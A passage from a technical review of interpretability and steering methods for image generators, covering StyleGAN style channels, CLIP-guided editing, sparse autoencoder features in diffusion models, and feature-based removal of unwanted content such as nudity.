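Research on describing a generator's internal state in words has since moved to diffusion models. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about a picture from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 partway through generation. From the sixth of 28 denoising steps, the language model can often answer questions about details still blurred or invisible in the picture decoded at that point.

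The answers can also help researchers find the parts of the generator responsible for an attribute. For door colour, for example, Yamamoto and colleagues generated two pictures from the same starting noise, one from a prompt with a red door and one from a prompt with a blue door. They then estimated how much each of 1,375 components contributed to the difference in the answers. Averaged over five attributes, copying the outputs of the top four components from one run into the other changed the attribute in 56 per cent of cases, and copying those of the top 32 changed it in 86 per cent. With randomly chosen components, the figure never rose above 12.5 per cent.

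This is good evidence that a question in words can locate components that matter, although another AI model judged the results and no people checked its judgements. But the copied values have to come from a second picture that already has the desired attribute. To steer without a second picture, Yamamoto and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter, which adds weights to the generator, for each attribute. So this work also doesn't search for a named unit and switch it on.

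### StyleGAN2's style channels

Methods that started from a user's phrase mostly used StyleGAN2, whose design provides convenient controls. Many earlier GANs feed their random numbers into the first layer only. StyleGAN2 first converts them into an intermediate list of 512 numbers, then uses that list to calculate one number for every channel in every layer. This number, called the style parameter, rescales the layer's weights to set how strongly the channel's map varies. The rescaling applies only to that picture and doesn't change the stored weights.

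*StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) calls each of these parameters a style channel. A generator of 1,024 by 1,024 pixel pictures has 9,088 style channels, of which 6,048 control the maps that build up the picture and 3,040 control the conversion to colour. Unlike a unit, a style channel has only one value for the whole picture, so raising it can't place a door at a chosen spot.

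Many style channels still have local effects, because the map they control matters only in certain places. Wu and colleagues calculated which parts of 1,000 pictures each channel would change and compared those parts with a segmentation of each picture. In a generator of faces, 1,871 of the 6,048 map channels (31 per cent) consistently affected one region, such as the hair or the mouth. Separate channels controlled whether an ear was visible, what shape it was and whether it had an earring. The proportion was 15 per cent for cars and 8 per cent for bedrooms.

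Wu and colleagues also measured how closely single numbers correspond to attributes such as lipstick or grey hair. One of their scores, disentanglement, is 1 when each number relates to at most one attribute. Style channels scored 0.75, the intermediate list 0.54 and the original random numbers 0.31. High disentanglement is useful for editing because changing a number that relates to only one attribute should leave the others unchanged.

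To find the channel for a particular attribute, they collected pictures that had it and looked for channels whose values differed most consistently from the average. Of the 26 attributes they tried, 16 had at least one channel that controlled the attribute by itself, and grey hair had exactly one. The other ten attributes, including "young" and "chubby", had none, presumably because they involve several visible changes at once. Usually 10 to 30 example pictures were enough, but the user still had to find them.

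### StyleCLIP: scoring channels against a phrase

*StyleCLIP* (Patashnik, Wu and colleagues, 2021) replaced the example pictures with a typed phrase. It describes three methods. The one closest to forcing a neuron on is called global directions and has five steps.

1. For each style channel c, generate 100 pairs of pictures. The two pictures in a pair are identical except that one has the channel raised by five standard deviations and the other has it lowered by the same amount. Embed all of them with CLIP, subtract the lowered picture's vector from the raised one's, and average the differences. The result, Δi_c, is the shift that the channel causes in CLIP's space.

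2. Take the user's phrase, such as "a sports car", and a neutral phrase, such as "a car". Insert each into 80 templates like "a bad photo of a …" and average the resulting text vectors. Subtract the neutral average from the target average and scale the difference to length 1. This gives Δt, the direction of the requested change.

3. Calculate each channel's relevance, Δi_c · Δt. It is large when changing the channel moves pictures in the same direction as the change in wording.

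4. Set every relevance whose size is below a threshold, β, to zero. The remaining values form the edit, Δs.

5. Add the edit to the picture's style parameters, s, and run the generator:

s′ = s + α × Δs

The number α is the steering strength. A toy version with two-dimensional vectors shows how the selection works. Suppose that the requested change is Δt = (0.6, 0.8) and that β is 0.2:

| Channel | Shift in CLIP's space | Relevance | Entry in the edit |
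|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.00 | 0 |
| C | (0.1, 0.05) | 0.10 | 0 |
| D | (−0.3, −0.1) | −0.26 | −0.26 |

With α = 2, the edit raises channel A by 1 and lowers channel D by 0.52. It leaves channel B unchanged because B's effect on the picture, though strong, is at right angles to the request. Channel C also stays unchanged because its effect, though roughly in the requested direction, is too weak to pass the threshold.

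The method compares two differences because a picture and a phrase are hard to match directly. A picture of a car also contains a road, a sky and a certain light that are not in the phrase. These largely cancel out when both pictures in a pair share them. The user also has to supply the neutral phrase, which *Robust Text-driven Image Editing Method that Adaptively Explores Directions in Latent Spaces (2023)* lists as a limitation.

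StyleCLIP's score is also based on better evidence than the overlap scores used in dissection. StyleCLIP first changes each channel and measures the result, so the score already reflects what the channel causes. But the score is an average over 100 pictures, and a channel could behave differently in the picture the user wants to edit.

### What StyleCLIP could and couldn't change

The threshold β controls how many side effects an edit has. With the phrase "grey hair" and a high β, only the hair colour changes. A lower β changes more channels, which also adds wrinkles and alters the face shape. Patashnik and colleagues started with 20 active channels for photographs of faces and 100 for cars. Some requests need a low threshold because an attribute like age involves hair, skin and wrinkles together.

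Patashnik and colleagues present their results mainly as example pictures, without a success rate. The examples cover hairstyles, expressions, types of car and breeds of dog, and include some failures. Turning tigers into lions worked well because it mostly involves changing colour and texture, but turning tigers into wolves requires a different shape and sometimes failed. The word "Trump" gave other people's faces blond hair and squinting eyes, but not his likeness.

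To put purple flowers on the lawn this way, a user might type "a lawn with purple flowers" and give "a lawn" as the neutral phrase. The generator would need to have learned to draw flowers, and the edit would apply to the whole image. A flower bed behind the lawn might well turn purple too.

*StyleMC (2021)* finds an edit across many channels by generating 128 random pictures and gradually adjusting a single direction until, according to CLIP, the pictures match the phrase. The same direction then works on any picture. *CLIP2StyleGAN (2021)* first finds the main ways in which pictures differ in CLIP's space, then uses CLIP's text network to name each one. Like MILAN, it builds a list of described controls in advance, but it does so without human annotators.

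### Matching units by where they are active

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On-the-fly Object Detection using StyleGAN with CLIP Guidance*, used CLIP to match text to individual units of a StyleGAN generator trained on satellite pictures. For each unit, they took the generated pictures in which it was most active and blacked out everything except the regions of high activation. They scored the unit by the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of these masked pictures and that of a typed phrase, such as "an aerial photograph of airplanes". They kept the highest-scoring unit in each layer whose grid was 16 by 16 or finer.

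*D-Scope* matched sparse autoencoder features to a phrase in a very similar way in 2026. But Lu and colleagues wanted to detect aeroplanes rather than draw them. They used the units' activations to mark the planes in generated pictures and trained a separate detector on the marked pictures, without ever forcing the units on.

The detector's performance is a rough measure of how good the units were. Lu and colleagues report its F1 score, which combines the share of real planes that the detector found with the share of its detections that were correct. The detector scored 0.31 when trained on labels from the units alone. Discarding pictures in which CLIP found a poor match between the marked region and the phrase raised the score to 0.42, while a detector trained on human labels for real satellite pictures scored 0.78. Some of that gap comes from the difference between generated and real pictures,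 so the lower scores understate how well the units matched planes. In one failure, the detector mistook parts of a white terminal building for aircraft.

### Paint by Word: a phrase and a place

StyleCLIP accepts any phrase but doesn't let the user choose where in the picture to apply it. *Paint by Word*, by Bau and colleagues, lets the user paint over part of a generated picture and type what should be there. The program then searches for new values for the generator's internal numbers inside the painted area.

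The search can change the whole picture even when CLIP sees only the part inside the mask. When Bau and colleagues asked for a purple bed and let CLIP score only the bed, the rest of the bedroom changed too, because the generator computes the bed and the room from the same input. To keep the change inside the mask, they let the search alter only the generator's internal numbers for that region and held the rest at their original values. In BigGAN, these internal numbers are the activations after the first block of layers. In StyleGAN2, the masked region gets its own list of style numbers.

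The search minimises

−C(picture inside the mask, phrase) + λ × d(old picture, new picture outside the mask)

C is CLIP's similarity score and d measures how much the picture has changed. The first term rewards a match with the phrase, and the second penalises changes elsewhere, which can still occur because later layers mix neighbouring positions.

A high CLIP score doesn't guarantee a good picture. In a test without a mask, Bau and colleagues searched for "a photo of a yellow bird flying through the air" by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers in whatever direction raises the score fastest. The score rose steadily, but the result didn't look like a real bird. They got better pictures with CMA-ES, which tries many random variations and shifts towards the region where they score well on average. When people compared the two methods' pictures for 500 descriptions of birds,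 they found the CMA-ES picture more realistic 75.2 per cent of the time and more accurate 66.2 per cent.

### Three thousand beds

The main study used 300 generated bedrooms, with a mask over one bed in each. Bau and colleagues applied ten words to every bed, drawn from a set of 50, which made 3,000 edits. For each edit, two people compared the old and new pictures without knowing which was which. They chose the one that fitted the word better and, separately, the one that looked more realistic. The table gives the percentage of edits on which both people agreed:

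| Type of word | New picture fits better | Old picture fits better | New picture less realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 72.8 | 3.9 | 48.8 |
| Texture | 46.5 | 13.2 | 34.1 |
| State | 40.6 | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| Style | 37.2 | 20.4 | 27.8 |
| Shape | 31.7 | 22.8 | 27.2 |

Two people guessing at random would both have picked the new picture 25 per cent of the time. The result for colour is far above that, and the result for shape is only a little above it. Colour edits also looked unrealistic most often. Some had visible flaws such as blurred colour, while others were well drawn but odd, like a gold bed in a cream room. The raters may therefore have marked down some edits for showing exactly what the word described.

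This is solid evidence that a typed word can recolour an existing object. Bau and colleagues also show new objects appearing in scenes generated by BigGAN, but only in selected examples, and they don't report how often this worked. BigGAN also produced poor results for things absent from its training data. For example, a request for a blue fire engine produced a distorted vehicle with some blue parts.

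Paint by Word changes whichever numbers inside the mask improve the score, without identifying a flower unit. The resulting values apply only to that picture, so a user who wants the same flowers on another lawn has to run the search again.

### Cost, vocabulary and inspection

| | Preparation | Each new edit | What the user can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | about 60,000 paid descriptions, then a run over the network | a text search, then an untested forcing step | a phrase for every unit |
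| StyleCLIP, global directions | about 4 hours on one graphics card | 72 milliseconds | a list of channels with their weights |
| Paint by Word | none beyond the ready-made networks | a search that can take minutes | the finished picture |

The human descriptions used to train MILAN cost roughly $4,800, at 8 cents each, but nobody has to pay for them again because the trained program can describe units in other networks. StyleCLIP's four-hour setup is needed once for each generator. Of its other two methods, one takes 98 seconds to search for each edit, and the other takes 10 to 12 hours to train for each phrase.

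CLIP lets users word their requests far more freely than MILAN's short descriptions do. But it scores every phrase, including phrases for things the generator can't draw, so one channel always scores best even when none is a good match. A search through written descriptions can return no match. Patashnik and colleagues warn that phrases unlike anything in CLIP's training pictures can't be expected to give a faithful edit.

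Written descriptions are the easiest to inspect, because a user can read them before changing the generator and find units they would not have thought to look for. In a separate test on recognition networks trained with blurred faces, Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN's descriptions to find 142 units that still responded to human faces. StyleCLIP's list of channels is harder to read, but unlike MILAN's descriptions, it comes with a measured effect for each channel. A user can also change one channel at a time to see what it contributes.

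## 2024 to 2026: sparse autoencoders find features in diffusion models

GAN Paint needed 20 units to draw a door, and StyleCLIP started with 100 channels to edit a photograph of a car. Conversely, some units contributed to more than one concept.

Single units are hard to steer with because a unit can serve several concepts and a concept can involve many units. Forcing on a unit used for both flowers and fences may produce some of each, and forcing on just one of the 20 units involved in a flower may produce nothing. From 2024 onwards, several groups addressed this in diffusion models by training sparse autoencoders to find features, which are combinations of units meant to represent one concept per combination.

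### Why concepts share units

Surkov and colleagues explain the sharing of channels by superposition. A network can represent a concept as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of channels, instead of reserving a channel for it. If all directions had to be at right angles, 1,280 channels could hold only 1,280 of them, but far more fit if they can overlap slightly. Surkov and colleagues cite a mathematical result that d channels can hold at least exp(dε²/8) directions, no two of which have a cosine similarity above ε. For 1,280 channels and an ε of 0.3, that is about 1.8 million directions.

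The overlaps cause interference when many concepts are present at once, but a single patch of lawn usually involves only a few. A toy layer with two channels can hold three concepts:

| Concept | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 1 | 0 |
| Flower | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Fence | −0.6 | 0.8 |

A flower raises both channels, but channel 2 is also high for fences. Raising only channel 2, by 4, has the same effect as adding 2.5 times the flower direction and 2.5 times the fence direction. To get only flowers, one has to raise both channels in the right proportion.

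Units in CLIP's image network also mix concepts. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) shows original units that respond to several unrelated things and autoencoder features that are more specific. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, likewise report that sparse autoencoders make individual neurons much more specific.

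### Directions before dictionaries

In 2022, Kwon, Jeong and Uh steered diffusion models using directions, without a dictionary. They worked in the bottleneck of the U-Net, a network that shrinks its grid and then enlarges it again. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) describes their method, which adds a direction for an attribute to the bottleneck activations during the steps that settle the picture's high-level content. Each denoising step combines an estimate of the finished picture with a term that points back towards the current noisy one. Kwon and colleagues used the altered activations for the estimate and the original activations for the other term.

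*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) shows that adding a difference between bottleneck activations can make a face smile. It also reports that the edits work without Kwon and colleagues' split treatment of the two terms, which mainly makes the edits stronger. Dense directions like the smile vector need no dictionary, but someone has to find a new one for each attribute. *FLUID* (2025), which alters faces in this space to hide people's identities, describes the key challenge as finding directions that leave unrelated features unchanged.

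*Cones* (2023) uses the term "concept neurons" differently, to mean weights that matter for one particular subject a user wants to reproduce. It locates them from statistics of the network's gradients. Combining the neurons for several subjects puts all those subjects in one picture. Storing the neurons takes about 10 per cent of the space that Custom Diffusion, an earlier customisation method, needs.

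### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes the list of activations at one position, h, and rewrites it as a sum of a few features. Its encoder gives every feature a score:

s = ReLU(TopK(W(h − b) + c))

W is a table of weights, and b and c are lists of constants, all of which the autoencoder learns. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. ReLU then sets any negative score to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's score by its decoder direction, f, and adds up the results:

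ĥ = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + b

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to minimise the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² between each activation list h and its reconstruction ĥ, over a very large number of lists. Researchers don't specify the features in advance, so they have to work out afterwards what each one stands for. The formula gives each feature one fixed direction, although some concepts may follow curved paths.

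Without a limit on the number of active features, an autoencoder with more features than channels could copy its input in many ways, and its features wouldn't need to mean anything. In the toy layer, the activations (3, 4) equal 5 × flower, but they also equal 6 × grass + 5 × fence. TopK with k = 1 allows only the first version, because it uses a single feature.

*CASL* (2026) gets the same preference with an older method, the L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the scores to the error. The penalty is 5λ for the flower and 11λ for the mixture of grass and fence. Penalising the number of active features would be closer to the goal, but that number changes in whole steps, so it is hard to minimise by making small adjustments to the weights. Unlike most such work, *CASL* also uses labelled examples to align some of the features with concepts that people have chosen.

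Real activations rarely fit so neatly. Take h = (3.2, 3.9), and suppose that the encoder scores each feature by the product of its direction with h, with b and c at zero:

| Feature | Score | After TopK with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 3.2 | 0 |
| Flower | 5.04 | 5.04 |
| Fence | 1.2 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 5.04 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (3.02, 4.03), and the squared error is about 0.05. Keeping all three scores would overshoot, giving (5.50, 4.99), because the grass and fence scores partly repeat the flower score.

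Some features may never rank among the top k, so they stop learning. Surkov and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it had stayed at zero for 10 million training examples. They added a second error term that trained the dead features to reconstruct what the active ones missed, and ended up with no dead features.

Adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the original activations switches the feature on and keeps whatever the dictionary failed to capture. Raising the feature's score and running the decoder would discard it. Suppose a patch of bare grass has the activations (4, 0.5). The autoencoder finds 4 × grass and reconstructs (4, 0), losing the 0.5, which might be part of the grass's texture. Raising the flower score to 5 and decoding gives (7, 4), while adding 5 × flower to the original activations gives (7, 4.5), which keeps the 0.5.

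With ten active features per position, Surkov and colleagues' dictionary for one block explained 73.7 per cent of the variance in that block's activations. Replacing the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction visibly changed small parts of the picture, so they add the direction to the original activations instead.

### Editing a CLIP embedding

In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder to the input of Kandinsky 2.2, a diffusion model that can take a CLIP vector in place of a prompt. Daujotas trained the autoencoder on the CLIP vectors of 1.4 million photographs. To edit a picture, the user changes some of its vector's features, the program adds back the part of the vector that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and Kandinsky generates a new picture from the result.

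The dictionary had room for 163,840 features, but about 105,000 of them were dead. The other 58,000 included features for golden retrievers, a subject being held, and three of something. To preview a feature, Daujotas added it to a standard picture at 7.5 times its highest natural activation. A human rater judged that 88 per cent of 200 randomly chosen previews clearly showed the intended change. In a sample of 200 labels written by an AI model, 63 per cent were rated good or great.

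This result is encouraging for single features, but it relies on one person's ratings and very strong settings. A CLIP vector also describes the whole picture, so adding a flower feature to it can't put the flowers in the lower left of the lawn.

### Inside SDXL Turbo

Surkov and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders inside the generator, where each position on the grid has its own activations. SDXL Turbo has 11 transformer blocks that mix the prompt into the picture, and each block adds an update to the activations it receives. They switched off the blocks one at a time, chose the four with the greatest effect on the picture, and trained an autoencoder on the updates from each. The 1.5 million prompts produced 384 million lists of activations per block. Each autoencoder's dictionary has 5,120 features, four for every channel.

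To find out how specific the features were, they took ten pictures in which a feature was highly active and measured how similar the pictures were to one another, using CLIP. They did the same for the blocks' own neurons:

| Block | What it seems to control | Similarity, features | Similarity, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | composition | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 | unclear | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 | local detail | 0.74 | 0.67 |
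| up.0.1 | colour, texture and style | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Random pictures scored 0.57, and pictures from the same prompt scored 0.89. The features are more specific than the neurons on average, but scores within each group typically varied by about 0.1, so many neurons must be as specific as a typical feature. In mid.0, the two averages differ by only 0.03.

The composition block's features were the easiest to name. GPT-4o, an AI model that accepts images, generated captions such as "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" from pictures with different levels of activation. Surkov and colleagues then ran the 100 prompts closest to each caption through SDXL Turbo. The feature was active somewhere in 60 per cent of the pictures, compared with 6 per cent for random prompts. When it wasn't active, the caption may have been wrong, or SDXL Turbo may not have drawn what the prompt described.

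They also switched on each of these features with an empty prompt and all the block's other features off. The resulting pictures had an average CLIP similarity of 0.19 to the feature's caption, compared with 0.21 for pictures in which the feature was naturally active and 0.12 for random pictures. GPT-4o had never seen the empty-prompt pictures, so this is good evidence that many of these features cause what their captions describe.

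The blocks differ in how far their effects spread across the image. When Surkov and colleagues strengthened a feature where it was already active, pixels in that region changed about three times as much as pixels elsewhere for the style block, but only about 1.3 times as much for the composition block. (Their table's caption lists the two regions in the opposite order, but their text supports this reading.) The later blocks would therefore work better for adding something to one part of an image, such as flowers in a corner.

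Features in the detail block seem to depend on their surroundings. With an empty prompt, they produced abstract pictures that were hard to relate to what the features responded to. Surkov and colleagues think these features often need suitable features in other blocks to draw anything, much as the door units in the church generator needed a wall to draw a door. Visitors to the project's website, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, can try more than 20,000 features.

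### RIEBench: choosing features from a pair of pictures

Surkov and colleagues also built a benchmark, RIEBench, to measure how well features transfer visual content from one picture to another. Each test uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a cute little pig with big eyes and a cute little bunny with big eyes. The generator draws both from the same starting noise, and a segmentation program outlines the pig and the bunny. In this example, the task is to make the bunny more like the pig.

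The program chooses features by comparing their shares of the total activation inside the two outlines:

score = (feature's activation in pig ÷ total in pig) − (feature's activation in bunny ÷ total in bunny)

A feature that averages 6 out of a total of 20 in the pig and 1 out of 25 in the bunny scores 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26. While generating the bunny picture, the program adds the highest-scoring features and subtracts the lowest-scoring ones.

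The benchmark has nine types of edit. Surkov and colleagues took about the first 50 prompt pairs of each type from an existing benchmark and discarded pairs with wrong pictures or outlines, leaving 296. One of the 27 pairs for adding an object puts flowers in a woman's black hair, which is similar to the lawn example.

They measured success by CLIP similarity to the new prompt, which shows how far the edit went, and LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, which shows how much of the original the edit disturbed. An ideal edit raises CLIP similarity a lot while keeping LPIPS low. They compared features with the 51,200 neurons inside each block, and with simple steering that copies a block's whole update from one picture into the other, without a dictionary.

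For a given LPIPS, features reached a higher CLIP similarity than either alternative in eight of the nine types of edit. The exception was deleting an object, which often reappeared elsewhere in the picture. Other researchers have since used features specifically to remove content. Surkov and colleagues present their results as curves, without a summary score, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. They call the simple steering "highly effective", and their own results approach those of simple steering as they transfer more features. The dictionary's main benefit here seems to be finer control over how much to transfer.

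RIEBench also tests an easier task than finding a flower feature and switching it on, because some of its edits move 160 features at once, and choosing them requires a second picture that already contains the flowers. In 2026, Xu and colleagues removed the need for that picture by choosing a feature from a typed phrase.

The selected features came mostly from the detail and style blocks and rarely from the composition block. This surprised Surkov and colleagues, because composition features had some of the strongest effects in their manual tests. The reason is probably that the two pictures in each pair were made from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, so they already shared most of their composition.

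### More steps and other generators

Surkov and colleagues trained the autoencoders only on single-step generations from SDXL Turbo. The autoencoders still explained most of the variance in activations when SDXL Turbo ran for four steps and when the slower SDXL model ran for 20. For most of the process, the active features changed little from one step to the next. This makes it reasonable to use the same feature at every step, although the SDXL pictures they show are selected examples.

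SDXL needs one adjustment because it uses classifier-free guidance. At each step the network runs once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

prediction = without + w × (with − without)

Suppose that adding a feature to a run shifts the network's output in that run by e. Adding it to both runs shifts the final prediction by only e, because the difference between the two outputs stays the same. Adding it only to the run with the prompt shifts the prediction by w × e, where w is the guidance scale. Adding it to that run and subtracting it from the other shifts the prediction by (2w − 1) × e. With w at 7.5, a common setting, the three shifts are e, 7.5e and 14e.

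This fits what Surkov and colleagues saw with a tiger-texture feature. Adding it to both runs had no visible effect even at double strength, while adding it to one run and subtracting it from the other worked best.

They also trained an autoencoder on Flux-schnell, a newer generator that uses transformer layers instead of a U-Net. They chose the 18th layer because it had the strongest effect in earlier trials. To get high-quality results, they had to add the feature's direction to the output of every layer from that one on. Features learned from one-step pictures also worked when Flux-dev, a related model, generated pictures in 25 steps. The evidence again consists of examples.

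### Predicting the layout at the first step

The effect of a change depends heavily on when during generation it starts. In SDXL, Surkov and colleagues found that starting a change later preserved more of the original picture, and that style features began to work later than composition features. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) studied timing in Stable Diffusion 1.4, run for 50 steps. They trained separate autoencoders, each with 5,120 features, on activations from the start, middle and end of the process.

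Tinaz and colleagues labelled the features automatically, much as Bau and colleagues had labelled GAN units. They generated pictures from 40,000 prompts and used three vision programs to name the objects, find them and trace their outlines. A feature got an object's label if the IoU between its active region and the object's outline was above 0.5. *GAN Dissection* required only 0.05, though the two teams set their activation thresholds differently. A feature can have several labels, and some features have no clear meaning. Some were active only in a corner or along an edge, whatever the picture showed. The team suspects that the autoencoder uses these to reduce its error when it can't find enough meaningful features to fill its quota.

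The researchers used the labels to predict where objects would appear. At each position, they averaged the word vectors of the most active features' labels. They then marked the positions where this average was close to the vector for a noun in the prompt, such as "church". In a test on 5,000 new prompts, features from the bottleneck at the first step predicted the objects' final outlines with an average IoU of about 0.26, although the model's estimate of the finished picture showed nothing recognisable at that point. Accuracy rose until about the middle of the process and then levelled off.

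An IoU of 0.26 indicates only a rough location. The bottleneck's grid has only 8 by 8 positions, and the outlines used for checking came from programs that make mistakes. Some of the accuracy may also reflect where things usually appear, since a generator tends to put the sky at the top. Changing the features is a better test of whether they affect the layout.

### What can still change, and when

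Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture. They added the directions of all the features with that object's label inside the chosen quarter and subtracted them everywhere else. They used ten objects, including a bee, a book and a dog, and counted an edit as successful if the object's centre was in the right quarter. This would happen 25 per cent of the time by chance.

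Each style edit added a single feature at every position. The three styles were a cartoon look, sea and sand, and painting, each applied to 1,000 prompts. An edit counted as successful if it increased the picture's CLIP similarity to the style's labels.

| Stage of the change | Object in the right quarter | Successful style edits | Average rise in CLIP similarity | LPIPS of style edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
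| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Tinaz and colleagues found that changes made early in the generation process could move objects, but attempts to change the style at that stage mostly changed the composition instead. Changes made in the middle of the process could alter the style while leaving the objects in place. Late changes altered only fine texture.

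The result for layout is strong. The style percentages are less informative because any rise in CLIP similarity counts as a success, so even a meaningless change might pass about half the time. The average rise is a better measure, and it was about three times as large in the middle as at either end.

The comparison between stages isn't perfectly even. Each stage has its own autoencoder, so Tinaz and colleagues had to match style features across stages by the similarity of their labels, and some matches may have been poor. They also used different strengths at different stages, such as 4,000 in the early stage and 400 in the middle stage to move objects. They think early changes needed the larger value because information can bypass the bottleneck through the U-Net's skip connections and through the run without the prompt. Changes in the middle stage distorted the picture even at the lower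 strength, so a higher one probably wouldn't have helped.

For the lawn, these results suggest adding the flowers early in the process, before the layout is settled. Turning existing white flowers purple could wait until the middle, although Tinaz and colleagues tested changes to overall style, not to the colour of single objects. Adding something late may replace what is already there. When they once tried to move a book in the middle of the process, a teacup at the chosen spot turned into a book.

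### Dictionaries that take time into account

With separate dictionaries, a user has to find the flower feature again for each stage, because the feature at the start has no built-in connection to the one in the middle. A single dictionary for all steps avoids this, but the activations change as the noise disappears, so the same flower might produce values around 8 at one step and around 2 at another.

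Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, deal with this by adjusting the activations before the autoencoder sees them:

adjusted x = x × (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

A small network learns the scale and shift for each step t. If the scale is −0.75 at the step with the larger values, 8 becomes 2, and one feature can respond to the flower at both steps. Huang and colleagues initialise this network from the part of the generator that already adapts its activations to the step.

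They trained autoencoders on all 28 layers of PixArt, a generator built from transformer layers. The adjustment reduced the average squared error on new pictures from 0.0123 to 0.0102 and raised the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed activations from 0.935 to 0.944. A change unrelated to time, training on a random sixteenth of the positions in each picture, raised the similarity more, to 0.962 without the adjustment and 0.964 with it.

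Huang and colleagues also replaced PixArt's activations with the reconstructions and measured picture quality using FID, where lower is better. FID was 7.30 for the original model, 7.93 with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 7.45 with TIDE. But in a separate comparison at the second-to-last layer, the ordinary autoencoder did slightly better, with 7.34 against TIDE's 7.64. So the adjustment helps a single dictionary fit many steps, but it doesn't consistently improve the finished pictures. The edits they show, such as ageing a face or removing Rococo ornament from a building, are individual examples.

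*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that much of the activations' content carries over from one step to the next. An autoencoder that takes the whole sequence as input uses most of its features to describe this repeated content, so those features are spread across the process and don't show at which step anything happened.

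Their solution is to predict each step's activations from the previous step and keep only the part that the prediction misses. In a simplified case with one number per step, suppose that a flower first appears at the third of six steps and then fades by a fifth each time:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.56 |
| Prediction (0.8 × previous) | – | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.56 |
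| Left over | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Yeung and colleagues recorded activations from the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six of its 50 steps. For each position and each pair of neighbouring steps, they fit a table of weights that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. These predictions alone explained about two-thirds of the variance at the later steps. The leftover, which is the part the prediction misses, shows when something new, such as a flower, appeared. One autoencoder then learned from the first activation and all the leftovers together, so a single feature covers the whole process.

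As intended, most features became specific to a particular time. For 64 per cent of them, at least three-fifths of the activity fell on one transition between steps, compared with 4 per cent of features in an autoencoder trained on the raw sequence. Part of that gap comes from measuring activity with the same predictions that the method uses. When activity was measured without them, the figures were 59 and 37 per cent.

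Yeung and colleagues tested whether the features could be used to identify when a change was made during generation. They took 290 prompt pairs from RIEBench and switched from one prompt to the other partway through, for example from a cat to a tiger. They did this at four different times and tried to recover the time from the five features that changed most. The new method was right in 60 per cent of cases and the autoencoder trained on the raw sequence in 25 per cent, the same as guessing. In a second generator, they switched the picture's class instead of its prompt. A classifier using five features identified the time in 62 per cent of cases with the new method and 54 per cent with a dictionary like TIDE's, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

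Such a feature's direction changes as the picture develops, so steering with it means adding a different direction at each step and position. Yeung and colleagues compared designs at equal image distortion. Theirs produced the largest gain, but most differences were within the margin of error, so better timing information has not yet led to clearly better edits. A classifier that used the five features to identify the type of edit scored 0.51, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

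## 2025: switching features off to remove content

The makers of an image generator may not want it to produce nudity or copy a living artist's style. Retraining it on a cleaned-up collection of pictures would be very expensive, so most earlier methods adjusted the weights of a finished generator. These adjustments often make the generator worse at drawing related things. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark covering five of these methods, reports that generators struggle to draw motorbikes after a method removes bicycles.

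In 2025, several groups tried to remove content by switching off sparse autoencoder features, much as Bau and colleagues had removed trees by switching off units in a GAN. This doesn't change the model's weights, and is the main safety use of the method.

### Subtracting a phrase from the prompt

In *Concept Steerers*, Dahye Kim and Deepti Ghadiyaram worked on the text encoder, the part of the generator that turns the prompt into a list of vectors. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these vectors, so its features stand for patterns in text. To steer, the user types a second phrase that names the concept. The program encodes this phrase, keeps its strongest features and adds their decoder directions to the prompt's embedding:

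new embedding = prompt embedding + λ × (s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + …)

As before, s is a feature's score, f is its decoder direction, and λ is the steering strength. In an invented example, "purple flowers" scores 4 on a flower feature and 2 on a purple feature. With λ = −0.5, the program subtracts twice the flower direction and once the purple direction; it would add the same amounts if λ were 0.5.

The same strength setting also controlled style. The phrase "minimalist" made a landscape plainer at positive strengths and busier at negative ones, and "full shot" turned a close-up of a dog into a picture of the whole animal. These are selected examples. In another, adding winter to a picture of a tree with a bench also changed the style of the bench.

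The main test measured nudity on 4,703 prompts that contain no explicit words but often lead to explicit pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity in 17.8 per cent of its pictures. The figure fell to 2.59 per cent at λ = −0.1 and 0.36 per cent at λ = −0.5, compared with 0.45 per cent for TraSCE, the best earlier method. The autoencoder was trained on these same prompts, so the result may overstate how well the method works on new ones.

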